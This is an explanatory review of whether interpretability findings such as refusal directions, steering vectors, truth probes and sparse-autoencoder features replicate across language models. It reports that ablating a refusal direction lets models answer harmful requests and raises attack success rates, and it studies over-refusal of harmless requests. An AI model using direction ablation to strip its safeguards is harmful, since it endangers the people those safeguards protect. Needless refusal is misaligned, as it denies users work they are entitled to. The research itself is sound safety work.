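# Do interpretability findings hold across language models? Replication and transfer of refusal directions, steering vectors, truth probes and persona features

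## What an interpretability finding is, and what it means for it to reappear

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its output. Developers design a training process that sets the network's internal numbers, rather than writing the rules it follows themselves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

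Researchers have reported that some complicated-looking behaviours of large language models, such as refusing a dangerous request, seem to depend on a single direction in the space of the model's internal states. They can predict the behaviour by measuring the internal state along that direction, and change the behaviour by shifting the internal state along it. Most of these results first came from one model or a handful. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, wrote that no one had systematically studied how well mechanistic explanations generalize across models, and two years later Sharkey and colleagues still described the question as somewhat open. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what would count as the same result in a second model.

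### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from other tokens, and the last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation, or hidden state. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses Meta's Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Each of its activations is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

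The idea that such arrows carry meaning is called the linear representation hypothesis. The weak form holds that models encode some concepts as directions, and the strong form holds that they encode all or nearly all concepts this way. Braun judges the strong form almost certainly false for today's models and the weak form well supported. The findings that follow depend only on the weak form.

The commonest way to find a direction is the difference in means. A researcher collects activations on texts that show a concept and on texts that do not, and subtracts one average from the other:

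v = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

In a toy model whose activations are pairs of numbers, two harmful requests give (3, 4) and (5, 2), and two harmless ones give (0, 1) and (2, −3). The means are (4, 3) and (1, −1), so their difference is v = (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from activations. The simplest kind scores each activation h by computing w·h, where w is a fixed direction. With w = (0.6, 0.8), the harmful requests score 5.0 and 4.6, and the harmless ones 0.8 and −1.2. Probes are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here the harmful request scores higher in all four pairs, so the AUROC is 1. A harmless question about household poisons, with activation (4, 3.5), would score 5.2,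 higher than both harmful requests. The probe would then rank only four of six pairs correctly, and its AUROC would drop to 0.67.

### Steering, and why it differs from reading

Steering means changing activations while the model runs, most simply by adding a multiple of the vector:

h′ = h + αv

With α = 1, the harmless activation (0, 1) becomes (3, 5) and its score rises from 0.8 to 5.8. If v controls refusal, the model should now refuse a harmless request. Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce a behaviour. Ablation tests whether the behaviour needs the direction, by subtracting from each activation the part that lies along v, so that every score becomes zero.

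The strength α does not carry over from one model to another, because activations differ in scale between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the average variance per dimension within a class of texts at about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. They therefore compared directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, defined as the average shift in the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences.

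The direction that works best for reading a concept can also differ from the one that works best for steering it. In the toy example, the activations within each group spread unevenly. The Fisher discriminant, the direction that separates the groups most cleanly, corrects v for that spread and is near (0.85, 0.53), about 21 degrees from v. Sadeghi and Becker tested for the same difference on truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference in means than those that worked best for probing. A probe that works again in a second model is therefore weak evidence that the matching steering vector will work there too.

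Probes and mean differences start from a concept the researcher has chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations alone. An SAE is a small two-layer network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers try to work out afterwards what it responds to. The dictionary depends on the text used to train the SAE. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on ordinary pre-training text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had one. So when a feature fails to reappear in another model, it may be missing only from the SAE's dictionary and not from the model itself.

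A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a huge body of text (2 trillion tokens for Llama 2). Post-training turns it into an assistant through fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning from people's judgements of its replies.

Four kinds of finding recur in the replication literature. A refusal direction is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Arditi, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that it is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. A truth probe uses the activations a statement produces to score whether the statement is true. A steering vector is any direction researchers add to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Braun's set of 36 behaviours includes a preference for small immediate rewards and a willingness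 to manipulate people. A persona feature is a direction, or an SAE feature, that tracks the character or trait a model is displaying.

### Four things that "it replicates" can mean

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposed five respects in which a mechanism in one model could correspond to a mechanism in another: function, position in the network, the point in training at which it appears, relation to other components, and geometric configuration. Trott then tested two of these, timing and position, on the Pythia models. This is about the easiest case available, because the developers released several copies of each size that differ only in their random starting values. Trott examined attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. These heads appeared at nearly the same moment in every copy, after about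 2 billion tokens of training, but the layers in which they appeared varied a good deal.

For directions and probes, the word "replicate" covers four separate claims.

The weakest form of reappearance is re-extraction, in which researchers run the same procedure from scratch on a new model and again get a vector or probe that works. Only the procedure carries over from the old model. Arditi and colleagues did this, computing a new refusal direction for each model they tested.

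A second claim is that the geometry is similar in both models, including the angles, clusters and number of dimensions. Researchers usually measure angles by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal. The directions for refusals on safety and content-policy grounds lie closer to one another than to those for refusals in which the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. A geometric replication would find the same grouping in another model, but it would not settle what the directions do, since in the same experiments steering along the different directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Braun similarly found that different styles of training prompt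 gave vectors for one behaviour that pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well.

Direct transfer is the stronger claim that a vector found in model A also works in model B. Transfer almost always needs a translation step, because two separately trained models have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions. Suppose a second toy model has the same activations as the first, rotated by a quarter turn. Running the recipe on it gives (−4, 3). The geometry is identical, since rotation preserves every angle. But the original vector (3, 4) is at right angles to (−4, 3), so adding it doesn't change the second model's refusal score.

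The remedy is to fit a map, h_B ≈ M·h_A + b, on texts run through both models. A steering vector is a difference between two points, so the offset b cancels and the vector becomes M·v in model B. A probe's score w·h_A has to be computed from h_B instead, which requires a map N fitted in the reverse direction, and the probe for B is then Nᵀw. Sadeghi and Becker fit both maps on neutral text without concept labels, so the concept itself plays no part in the fitting. This matters because, as *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) explains, a flexible map can synthesize the target model's own refusal direction, and then success would not show that the two models share anything. To guard against this, that paper uses a map that can only rotate and sends a random direction through the same map for comparison.

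The last claim is that the causal explanation also holds in the second model. If model A refuses because its activations move along one direction, then removing the matching direction in model B should stop it from refusing, and adding that direction should make it refuse.

### How refusal passes one test and fails another

The recipe for finding a refusal direction can work on a new kind of model even when the direction it finds does not transfer reliably to another. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applied this recipe to models that fill in masked tokens over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right, as ordinary chatbots do. Re-extraction succeeded in several of these models, with a single direction again governing refusal in each. But the direction from one of them did not reliably control refusal in a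 left-to-right Llama model.

It is less clear what that failure implies about refusal. As the rotated toy model shows, a vector can fail in another model's coordinates even when both models contain the same structure. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports supporting evidence from rotation experiments. Removing a rotated refusal direction made attacks succeed more often in every non-transformer architecture tested, while removing a random direction put through the same map had a much smaller effect. A failed transfer may be due to the coordinates or the quality of the map, so we can attribute it to a real difference between the models only after ruling those out.

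Re-extraction can also succeed while the causal explanation fails. For *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), researchers extracted a refusal direction in each of five model families and studied models that can call software tools. In every one, weaker activation along the direction predicted an unsafe tool call, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86. Ablating the direction lowered refusal of harmful text prompts in Command-R, and more weakly in Mistral and Llama. In Qwen and Gemma it *raised* refusal. Someone who wanted only a warning signal could call this a replication across all five families; someone who wanted to know what produces refusal could not. (A failed ablation does not prove that a model lacks a controlling direction, since the recipe may have picked a poor layer or token.)

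### Family, size, post-training and input

Researchers test whether a finding reappears in other model families and in other sizes of the same family. Moving to another family, such as from Llama to Qwen, changes nearly everything at once, including the training text, the tokenizer, the width of the activations and the developer's post-training. If the finding fails to reappear, it is hard to attribute the failure to any one cause. Moving between sizes within a family keeps much of this the same. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) found that a refusal vector mapped in either direction between the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2 had the same effect as one computed in the target model itself, although each plotted point averages only 15 responses.

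Post-training is the third axis. Transfer is easier between two models that share a base, because their activations start out in the same coordinates. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compares two variants of OLMo-3-7B, one post-trained to follow instructions and one to reason at length. Trait vectors from either variant made text expressing the trait easier to predict, whichever variant had written it. This did not happen across model families.

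The fourth axis is the input, which matters even within a single model. A vector that works on average can have no effect on a particular prompt, or can move the model the wrong way, in which case the input is called anti-steerable. Braun cites earlier tests on Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat in which a significant portion of inputs were anti-steerable, and behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other. If that holds more widely, some apparent differences between models may come from differences between test sets.

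### Why it matters whether findings carry over

Interpretability tools are built on one model's activations, so a probe that flags wrong answers, or a vector that suppresses a behaviour, does not work on the model's successor or on a competitor's model. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for studying transfer in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, because rebuilding the tools takes more work as new models appear faster. Safety monitoring that relies on activations has to be rebuilt for each release unless something transfers from the earlier model.

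A fair reply is that starting again can take little compute. Shnaidman and colleagues estimated their refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, with one pass through the model for each. Trott considers a broader version of this objection, that automated tools could analyse every new model as it arrives, and answers that making sense of the results would still require a theory of how models differ. The reply is also weaker for SAEs, which researchers must train layer by layer with considerable compute. Even for refusal, computing a direction is the easy part. Researchers still have to check, on labelled examples and by intervention, that the direction does in the new model what it did in the old one. For the Qwen and Gemma results above, that check would have changed the conclusion.

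How much of this work a developer can skip depends on which kind of replication holds. If only the recipe carries over, the developer has to repeat the extraction and validation for every model. Advocates of pragmatic interpretability, who judge a tool by its use on the model at hand, may accept that extra work. If vectors transfer through a map, the developer can reuse some of the labelled data. If the causal explanation is general, the developer can start on a new model with a tested hypothesis about why it refuses. In the opposite case, where networks mostly do not share their structure, researchers would have to pick a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year", as the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 in a passage that Trott quotes.

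## Theoretical arguments for and against shared structure across models

The warning about models that change every year comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that brought the universality hypothesis into interpretability. *Zoom In* proposed that different neural networks form analogous features and circuits, where a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Its argument, based on work with image classifiers, starts from a widely accepted fact: the first layer of a network trained on natural images learns Gabor filters, which respond to edges at particular angles. If later layers also hold meaningful features, it would be odd for only the first layer's features to recur across networks. And if the same features recur in several layers, the connections between them should too.

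"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes its evidence for shared features as anecdotal. It reports that a couple of simple features, such as curve detectors, appear in AlexNet, InceptionV1 and other image classifiers of different design, but leaves open whether these features are typical. It also explains that correlated activity is not enough to show that two models share a feature, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector would respond to many of the same photographs.

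The hypothesis was harder to check in language models because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Olah and colleagues had already found a mild case in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature across neurons that mostly detect dogs. According to a 2023 essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, superposition is so extensive in language models that researchers had found it much harder to discover the kinds of structure seen in vision models.

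### The platonic representation hypothesis

A second argument for shared structure concerns whole representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that the internal representations of different AI models are converging. They reported that larger vision and language models measure the distance between data points more similarly than smaller ones do. For example, if a vision model places a photo of a dog closer to a photo of a wolf than to a photo of a bus, a good language model will tend to arrange the captions the same way.

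Their explanation is that images and text are two views of one world. A model that predicts either kind of data well has to capture the process that generated it, so capable models trained on different data should end up with nearly the same statistical picture of reality. On this account, weak models fall short in different ways, so the hypothesis predicts that findings will carry over better between large models than between small ones.

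*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure does not show that two models represent the same thing, because they could have learned the same spurious correlation. *Zoom In* makes this point about fur and dogs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to, and that a representation depends on the input data as well as the model, so the model's capacity is unlikely to explain all of the similarity.

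The hypothesis also applies less directly to behaviours such as refusal, because it relies on models learning about the same world, and no fact about the world determines which requests an assistant should decline. Developers decide that in post-training. Two models might both represent harmfulness, since people often write about it, but connect it to refusal in different ways.

### Why the vectors do not match even if the structure does

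Even if both hypotheses are true, two models can hold the same structure in rotated coordinates because a network's output does not depend on any particular orientation, as in the earlier quarter-turn example.

A network uses an activation h only through weights that read from it, for example by computing a score w·h. If we rotate every activation by R and rotate the weights that read it by the same R, the score stays the same:

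(Rw)·(Rh) = w·h

The rotated network gives the same outputs as the original. Training optimizes outputs, so it does little to determine the orientation, and two training runs can produce different ones.

The same rotation makes a probe from the original model fail on the rotated copy. In the table, model A is the original toy model, with probe w = (0.6, 0.8), and model B is a copy rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, which moves each point (x, y) to (−y, x).

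| Request | Activation in A | A's probe in A | Activation in B | A's probe in B | Rotated probe in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (3, 4) | 5.0 | (−4, 3) | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Harmful 2 | (5, 2) | 4.6 | (−2, 5) | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Harmless 1 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | (−1, 0) | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Harmless 2 | (2, −3) | −1.2 | (3, 2) | 3.4 | −1.2 |

In B, A's probe ranks two of the four harmful–harmless pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.5. After rotation, the probe becomes (−0.8, 0.6) and reproduces every original score.

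A's steering vector, (3, 4), also leaves the score of B's first harmless request at 0.8. The rotated vector, (−4, 3), raises it to 5.8, as in A. The unrotated vector still moves the activation by five units, but in a direction unrelated to refusal, which in a real model may disturb something else.

A quarter turn is close to typical in high dimensions, because a random rotation leaves almost any vector nearly at right angles to its original direction. With 512 dimensions, the cosine similarity between the original and rotated vectors is typically around 0.04.

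### Matching features in 2024

One way around the coordinate problem is to ask whether features respond to the same text, which doesn't depend on orientation. Two groups did this in 2024 with sparse autoencoders, training or obtaining a separate SAE for each model. (Later methods train one dictionary on several models at once.)

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads and instead carries a running state from token to token. The two models share a tokenizer and training text. Wang and colleagues ran a million tokens through both and matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. The average correlation across these best matches was 0.74.

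That number is hard to interpret without knowing how high the score could realistically go. Comparing Pythia with a copy trained from a different random seed gave 0.76, and comparing two sets of SAEs trained on the *same* Pythia model gave 0.81. Much of the shortfall from a perfect 1 therefore came from the SAEs, and changing the architecture lowered the score only about 0.02 more than changing the seed did. Matching individual neurons instead of SAE features gave almost no similarity. Matched features also sat at similar relative depths. For example, a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 most often matched one around layer 12 of Mamba's 24.

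The average obscures a difference between simple and complex features. Most pairs with correlations near 1 were simple features that responded to single tokens, such as punctuation marks or word endings. Pairs of more complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and they often shared a theme but activated with different strengths on particular examples. Refusal and deception are presumably among the more complex features, for which the evidence of universality is weaker. Wang and colleagues also cautioned that SAEs capture only some of a model's features, and that the ones they miss may differ more between models.

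Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether matched features are arranged similarly in different models. Like Wang and colleagues, they paired features by correlated activity. They then compared the SAEs' decoder vectors for those features using two scores. SVCCA measures how well the two sets of vectors line up after the best linear transformation of each. RSA compares the distances between features in one model with the corresponding distances in the other.

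Middle layers gave the best results. Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. Their RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairings scored close to zero. If one feature space were a rotated copy of the other, RSA would be near 1, because rotation preserves every distance. The low RSA score suggests that models of different sizes share a linear similarity that is looser than a rotation, though noise in the SAEs could also have lowered the score.

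The scores also describe a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs with no shared keyword among their top tokens, and cases where several features matched the same partner. Typically about 20% of pairs remained, and removing the punctuation and padding pairs raised the scores considerably. The models in each comparison shared a tokenizer, and in the main comparisons they also came from the same developer. Lan and colleagues tested some groups of concepts separately, such as calendar terms, countries and emotions, all of which a model can learn from ordinary text.

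### Polymorphism as rotation

Two years later, McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested the rotation account directly on models that differ only in their random seed. One set was tiny transformers, with about 104,000 parameters each, trained to track nested brackets, and the other was nine copies of Pythia-70m. McCann trained an SAE on one copy and applied it to another's activations, measuring explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. At most internal layers of Pythia, explained variance was negative, meaning the SAE did worse than guessing the average.

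McCann then fitted the single rotation that best aligned the two copies' activations on one batch of text. With that correction, the same SAE reached between 0.85 and 0.99 on Pythia. The fitted rotations were indistinguishable from random rotations on several statistical tests, so knowing one copy's coordinates does not help predict another's.

On this basis, McCann proposes a refined version of universality, in which models of one architecture share features and circuits up to a rotation. This implies that, once researchers have fitted the rotation, tools defined on activations, such as SAEs, probes and steering vectors, should transfer better than tools defined on weights, such as ablating a particular attention head.

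The bracket models support the second half of this. McCann searched for the rearrangement of one copy's weights that best matched another's, and the remaining error was still more than 200 times the threshold set in advance. A component's importance in one copy also only moderately predicted its importance in another, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69. Yet in three of the four pairs, the copies' outputs were nearly identical. Networks can evidently compute the same function, and have the same activations up to rotation, while dividing the work differently among their components.

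The case for the first half is less complete, especially for steering. McCann took three vectors from one Pythia copy, for sentiment, name bias and numerical size, and added them unrotated to other copies. The vectors changed those copies' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but KL divergence, the measure used, shows only how far the output distribution moved, not whether the behaviour reversed. A large, irrelevant shift like the one in the toy example would produce the same result. McCann's steering results do not include the experiment that would confirm the prediction, which is to rotate the vectors first and check that they steer as intended.

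Rotation did not fully restore the features either. It raised the average correlation between a given SAE feature's activity in two Pythia copies from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44. McCann also trained separate SAEs on each copy, and the vectors they use to write features matched closely without any rotation, with an average best cosine similarity above 0.9. This is puzzling, because the best match should be below about 0.2 if the coordinates really differ by a random rotation. McCann attributes the failed transfer to the half of the SAE that reads activations, but both halves work in the same coordinates, so this doesn't explain why the vectors match.

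The largest model in the study has 70 million parameters, and McCann lists models above 10 billion as still to be tested. A pure rotation isn't defined between models of different widths, so researchers have to fit a more general map.

### What would justify extrapolation

None of this lets a researcher who has found a mechanism in one model predict which other models have it. Trott treats this as a sampling problem. Researchers study a few model instances, each defined by an architecture, a set of starting parameters and a training dataset, and want to draw conclusions about a population they seldom specify. Researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2, for example, would need to say which other models they expect to have it, and why.

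Each of Trott's five kinds of correspondence is a different claim that someone might extrapolate from one model to another. A functional claim is that each model has components that do a certain job, wherever they are. Trott regards this as the minimum, and probably the only strictly necessary, condition for calling two circuits the same. A positional claim is that those components sit at a similar depth, either absolute (layer 3) or relative (halfway up). A developmental claim is that they appear after a similar amount of training. A relational claim is that they connect to other components in similar ways, and a configurational claim is that they occupy a similar region of weight space or activation space. A refusal direction that points the same way in two models would be a configurational match, which is the least likely kind under the rotation argument unless someone first aligns the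 models' activation spaces.

Induction heads do well on this scheme. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, and an induction head is one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Induction heads appear in models of many sizes, emerge along similar training curves, work with a second head that reads from the previous token, and tend to sit at similar relative depths. The match partly extends beyond transformers. Wang and colleagues found that Mamba performs the same algorithm without attention heads, though it stores the information one token later.

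Trott suggests two reasons why induction heads generalise so well. Their function is defined over token sequences, which ties it closely to the training objective, and it may extend from exact repetition to more abstract patterns. Refusal, truthfulness and persona are less closely tied to the training objective because they are human categories that researchers bring to the model, so there is less reason to expect a mechanism for them to generalise.

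The previous-token heads in Trott's own test, which Trott calls 1-back heads, are simpler still. The sample was nine random seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters, measured at 16 points during training on ten English stories. Each head's score was the average share of attention that tokens gave to the one before them:

R = (1/(n−1)) · Σ A(i, i−1), summed over i = 2, …, n

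Here A(i, i−1) is the attention from token i to its predecessor in a sentence of n tokens. Trott then followed the highest-scoring head in each model over training. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between model sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more sharply. Their curves also agreed more closely with one another, which Trott notes is possibly consistent with the platonic hypothesis.

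The layer where the strongest head formed was less consistent. In the 14M model it was layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and it varied widely between model sizes, apart from some tendency towards the middle layers. Even this mechanism can change layers when only the seed changes, so a researcher can't assume that the best layer for a steering vector in one model will be the best in another.

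Trott identified the heads by where they attend and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the study leaves out the functional axis, which matters most. A related study, *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025), shows why this is a problem. It looked for heads that help a model interpret an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb", by attending to the word that settles its meaning. In Pythia-14M, heads that seemed to do this often stopped when the researchers moved that second word or changed its part of speech, but in Pythia-410M several heads kept doing it. Two models can therefore appear to share a mechanism on one set of sentences and diverge on another.

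A practical objection to this programme is that most developers release neither versions of a model trained from multiple random seeds nor intermediate checkpoints, so nobody can run Trott's test on their models. Trott concedes this and thinks the problem is even worse, because research and commercial interests determined which models people built, so existing models are not a representative sample of possible ones. Trott replies that a question can be important even if it is hard to study. Researchers can start with open suites such as Pythia and OLMo 2, but the field needs more models trained under controlled conditions.

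Popular open-weight models tend to have similar architectures, and their developers draw on overlapping web text and copy one another's post-training methods. A finding that holds in ten of these models is good evidence about the next model built the same way, but it is weaker evidence about language models in general than ten independent replications would be.

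## Refusal directions extracted afresh in many models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* introduced the refusal direction with results from 13 chat models in five families: Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), Yi (6 and 34 billion), Gemma (2 and 7 billion), Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). The developers of Llama and Gemma aligned their models with preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones, while those of Qwen and Yi used fine-tuning. So the result does not depend on one developer or one style of post-training, although all 13 models are transformers.

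### One recipe, thirteen vectors

For each model, Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference in mean activations at every layer and at each template token between the user's instruction and the model's answer. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens would yield 160 candidate vectors. They then tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

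Their claim that this vector is sufficient and necessary for refusal rests on two results. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and changed their other abilities little. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate classifier to judge whether each answer was unsafe.

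Because the researchers chose each vector partly for its effect on refusal, the 13 results show that every model tested has at least one direction with that effect, but not that the difference in means at an arbitrary layer will have it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most candidate directions were unusable because their side effects were too large. This may help explain why ablation raised refusal in Qwen and Gemma in *Behavior Beyond Text*, even though Arditi and colleagues had succeeded with both families.

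In the 2024 results, refusal depended on one direction in all the families, but the strength of that dependence varied. The Llama 2 models kept more of their refusal when they ran with their developer's default safety instructions, whereas the Qwen models behaved much the same with or without a default prompt. Further tests suggested that the wording of the prompts did not fully explain this difference.

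### From a line to a cone

A direction can be necessary and sufficient for refusal without being the only one. If refusal depends on several steps in sequence, breaking any of them will stop it. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for other refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They started from random vectors instead of subtracting averages, and adjusted the vectors with gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. They continued until adding more of a vector made refusal steadily more likely, and removing it stopped refusal without changing answers to harmless requests.

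They then searched for whole regions in which every direction has these properties. They call such a region a concept cone, and define it by a set of N basis vectors at right angles to one another:

cone = all sums λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). The λs cannot be negative because subtracting a refusal vector would weaken refusal, and the cone is meant to contain only directions that strengthen it.

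Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 random vectors from each cone and tested them. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they studied. Cones with more dimensions were less reliable, because more of the sampled vectors had little effect. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, quality dropped markedly beyond four dimensions. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

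Wollschläger and colleagues found that five perpendicular refusal directions need not be five separate mechanisms. They took a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. When they removed one of the two from the model's activations, the activation along the other fell in later layers. Directions that are perpendicular in one layer can still affect each other in later layers, because each layer computes a nonlinear function of the output of earlier layers.

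They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several refusal directions that were independent, in this sense, of one another and of the difference-in-means direction. Each new direction tended to have a weaker effect than the last, but the effects remained well above those of random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects of several directions added up when they were used together. The researchers also checked that input text can change the model's activation along the first of these directions, by constructing inputs that lowered it.

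This evidence has a weakness, which the researchers partly acknowledge. They trained all their directions to produce the same target answers, and they generated the refusals among those answers by steering with the difference-in-means vector. The search therefore favoured other ways of causing the behaviour that this vector causes. They note that more varied targets might reveal more distinct mechanisms, and that other regions of activation space may also control refusal.

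### Eleven kinds of refusal, one trade-off

The cones came from refusals of harmful requests, but models refuse for many other reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* extracts a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. The categories include crime, hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions, requests that assume the model has a body, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

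In Gemma, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, or an angle of 53 to 66 degrees, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along nearly any of them raised refusals at about the same rate, both of requests the model should refuse and of requests it should answer. At the strengths reported for Gemma, steering along any of the 11 directions made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer.

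These figures alone are weak evidence that the directions are interchangeable, because there is little room for directions to differ when a model refuses almost everything. The researchers also steered at lower strengths, where the directions for incomplete or impossible requests acted more gradually than the safety directions but followed the same trade-off. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left both rates at about 50%. The unsteered model starts at that level because of how the test set was built.

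The directions affected how the models refused. Steering with the direction for requests that assume the AI has a body made a model stress that it is not human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and safety directions made models talk about harm and illegality.

#### How both results can be true

Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may explain this. For each category, the researchers picked out the features that fired more often on refused prompts than on answered ones. A small core recurred across the categories, while a larger number appeared in only one or a few. The researchers could do this only for Gemma and Llama because they found no public SAE for their version of Qwen.

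Some simple geometry shows why a shared core would have this effect. Suppose each category's direction, with length 1, is the sum of a shared part along c and a specific part along sᵢ:

rᵢ = a·c + b·sᵢ, with a² + b² = 1

Suppose each category's refusal direction is a unit vector with a component of length a along a shared direction c, plus a part specific to that category. If the specific parts are at right angles to c and to one another, the cosine similarity between any two categories is a². Two directions with a cosine of 0.5, which are 60 degrees apart, therefore each have 71% of their length along c. The share is 63% for a cosine of 0.4 and 77% for 0.6. Adding any of these vectors therefore pushes the model towards refusal by a similar amount, and the specific part changes the wording.

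Perpendicular vectors can also share a component. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a component of 0.71 along the line midway between them, and five perpendicular unit vectors each have a component of 0.45 along the direction of their average. If a model decided whether to refuse using one score measured along a cone's central direction, adding any vector in the cone would raise that score. So a model could be making a single decision even if adding many different vectors causes it to refuse.

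Removal is a more demanding test. In the two-dimensional example, an activation of (3, 3) has a score of 4.2 along the middle line. Removing the first basis vector leaves (0, 3), which has a score of 2.1, so half the signal remains. With five dimensions, four-fifths would remain. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removal did work along many sampled vectors, so a single fixed readout is probably too simple. Their results better fit an explanation in which several signals influence one another before feeding into one decision. This also fits the additive effects of the independent directions, which they interpret as distinct mechanisms but which could equally be distinct inputs to the same mechanism.

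Removing a direction also separated the 11 categories more than adding one did. Without the safety direction, the models still declined many requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A component shared by all the categories broadly influenced refusal in all three models. The original claim therefore holds for safety refusals, the only kind Arditi and colleagues studied, but not for every kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal* makes no claim about models of 70 billion parameters or more, where the category directions might be more distinct.

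### Refusing the wrong requests

Refusal directions could be used to correct over-refusal, in which a model declines a safe request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to label the sentiment of a sentence that mentions killing. If over-refusal had its own direction, a developer could adjust it without weakening refusals of harmful requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studies this mainly in Llama-3.1-8B.

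They found that the model's middle layers group prompts mainly by task, so translation requests sit near other translation requests. Over-refused prompts lay inside these task clusters, a short distance from the prompts the model had answered, and not among the harmful prompts. The direction from answered to over-refused prompts differed by task. Intervening on the general refusal direction reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones, but a method that took the task into account did better.

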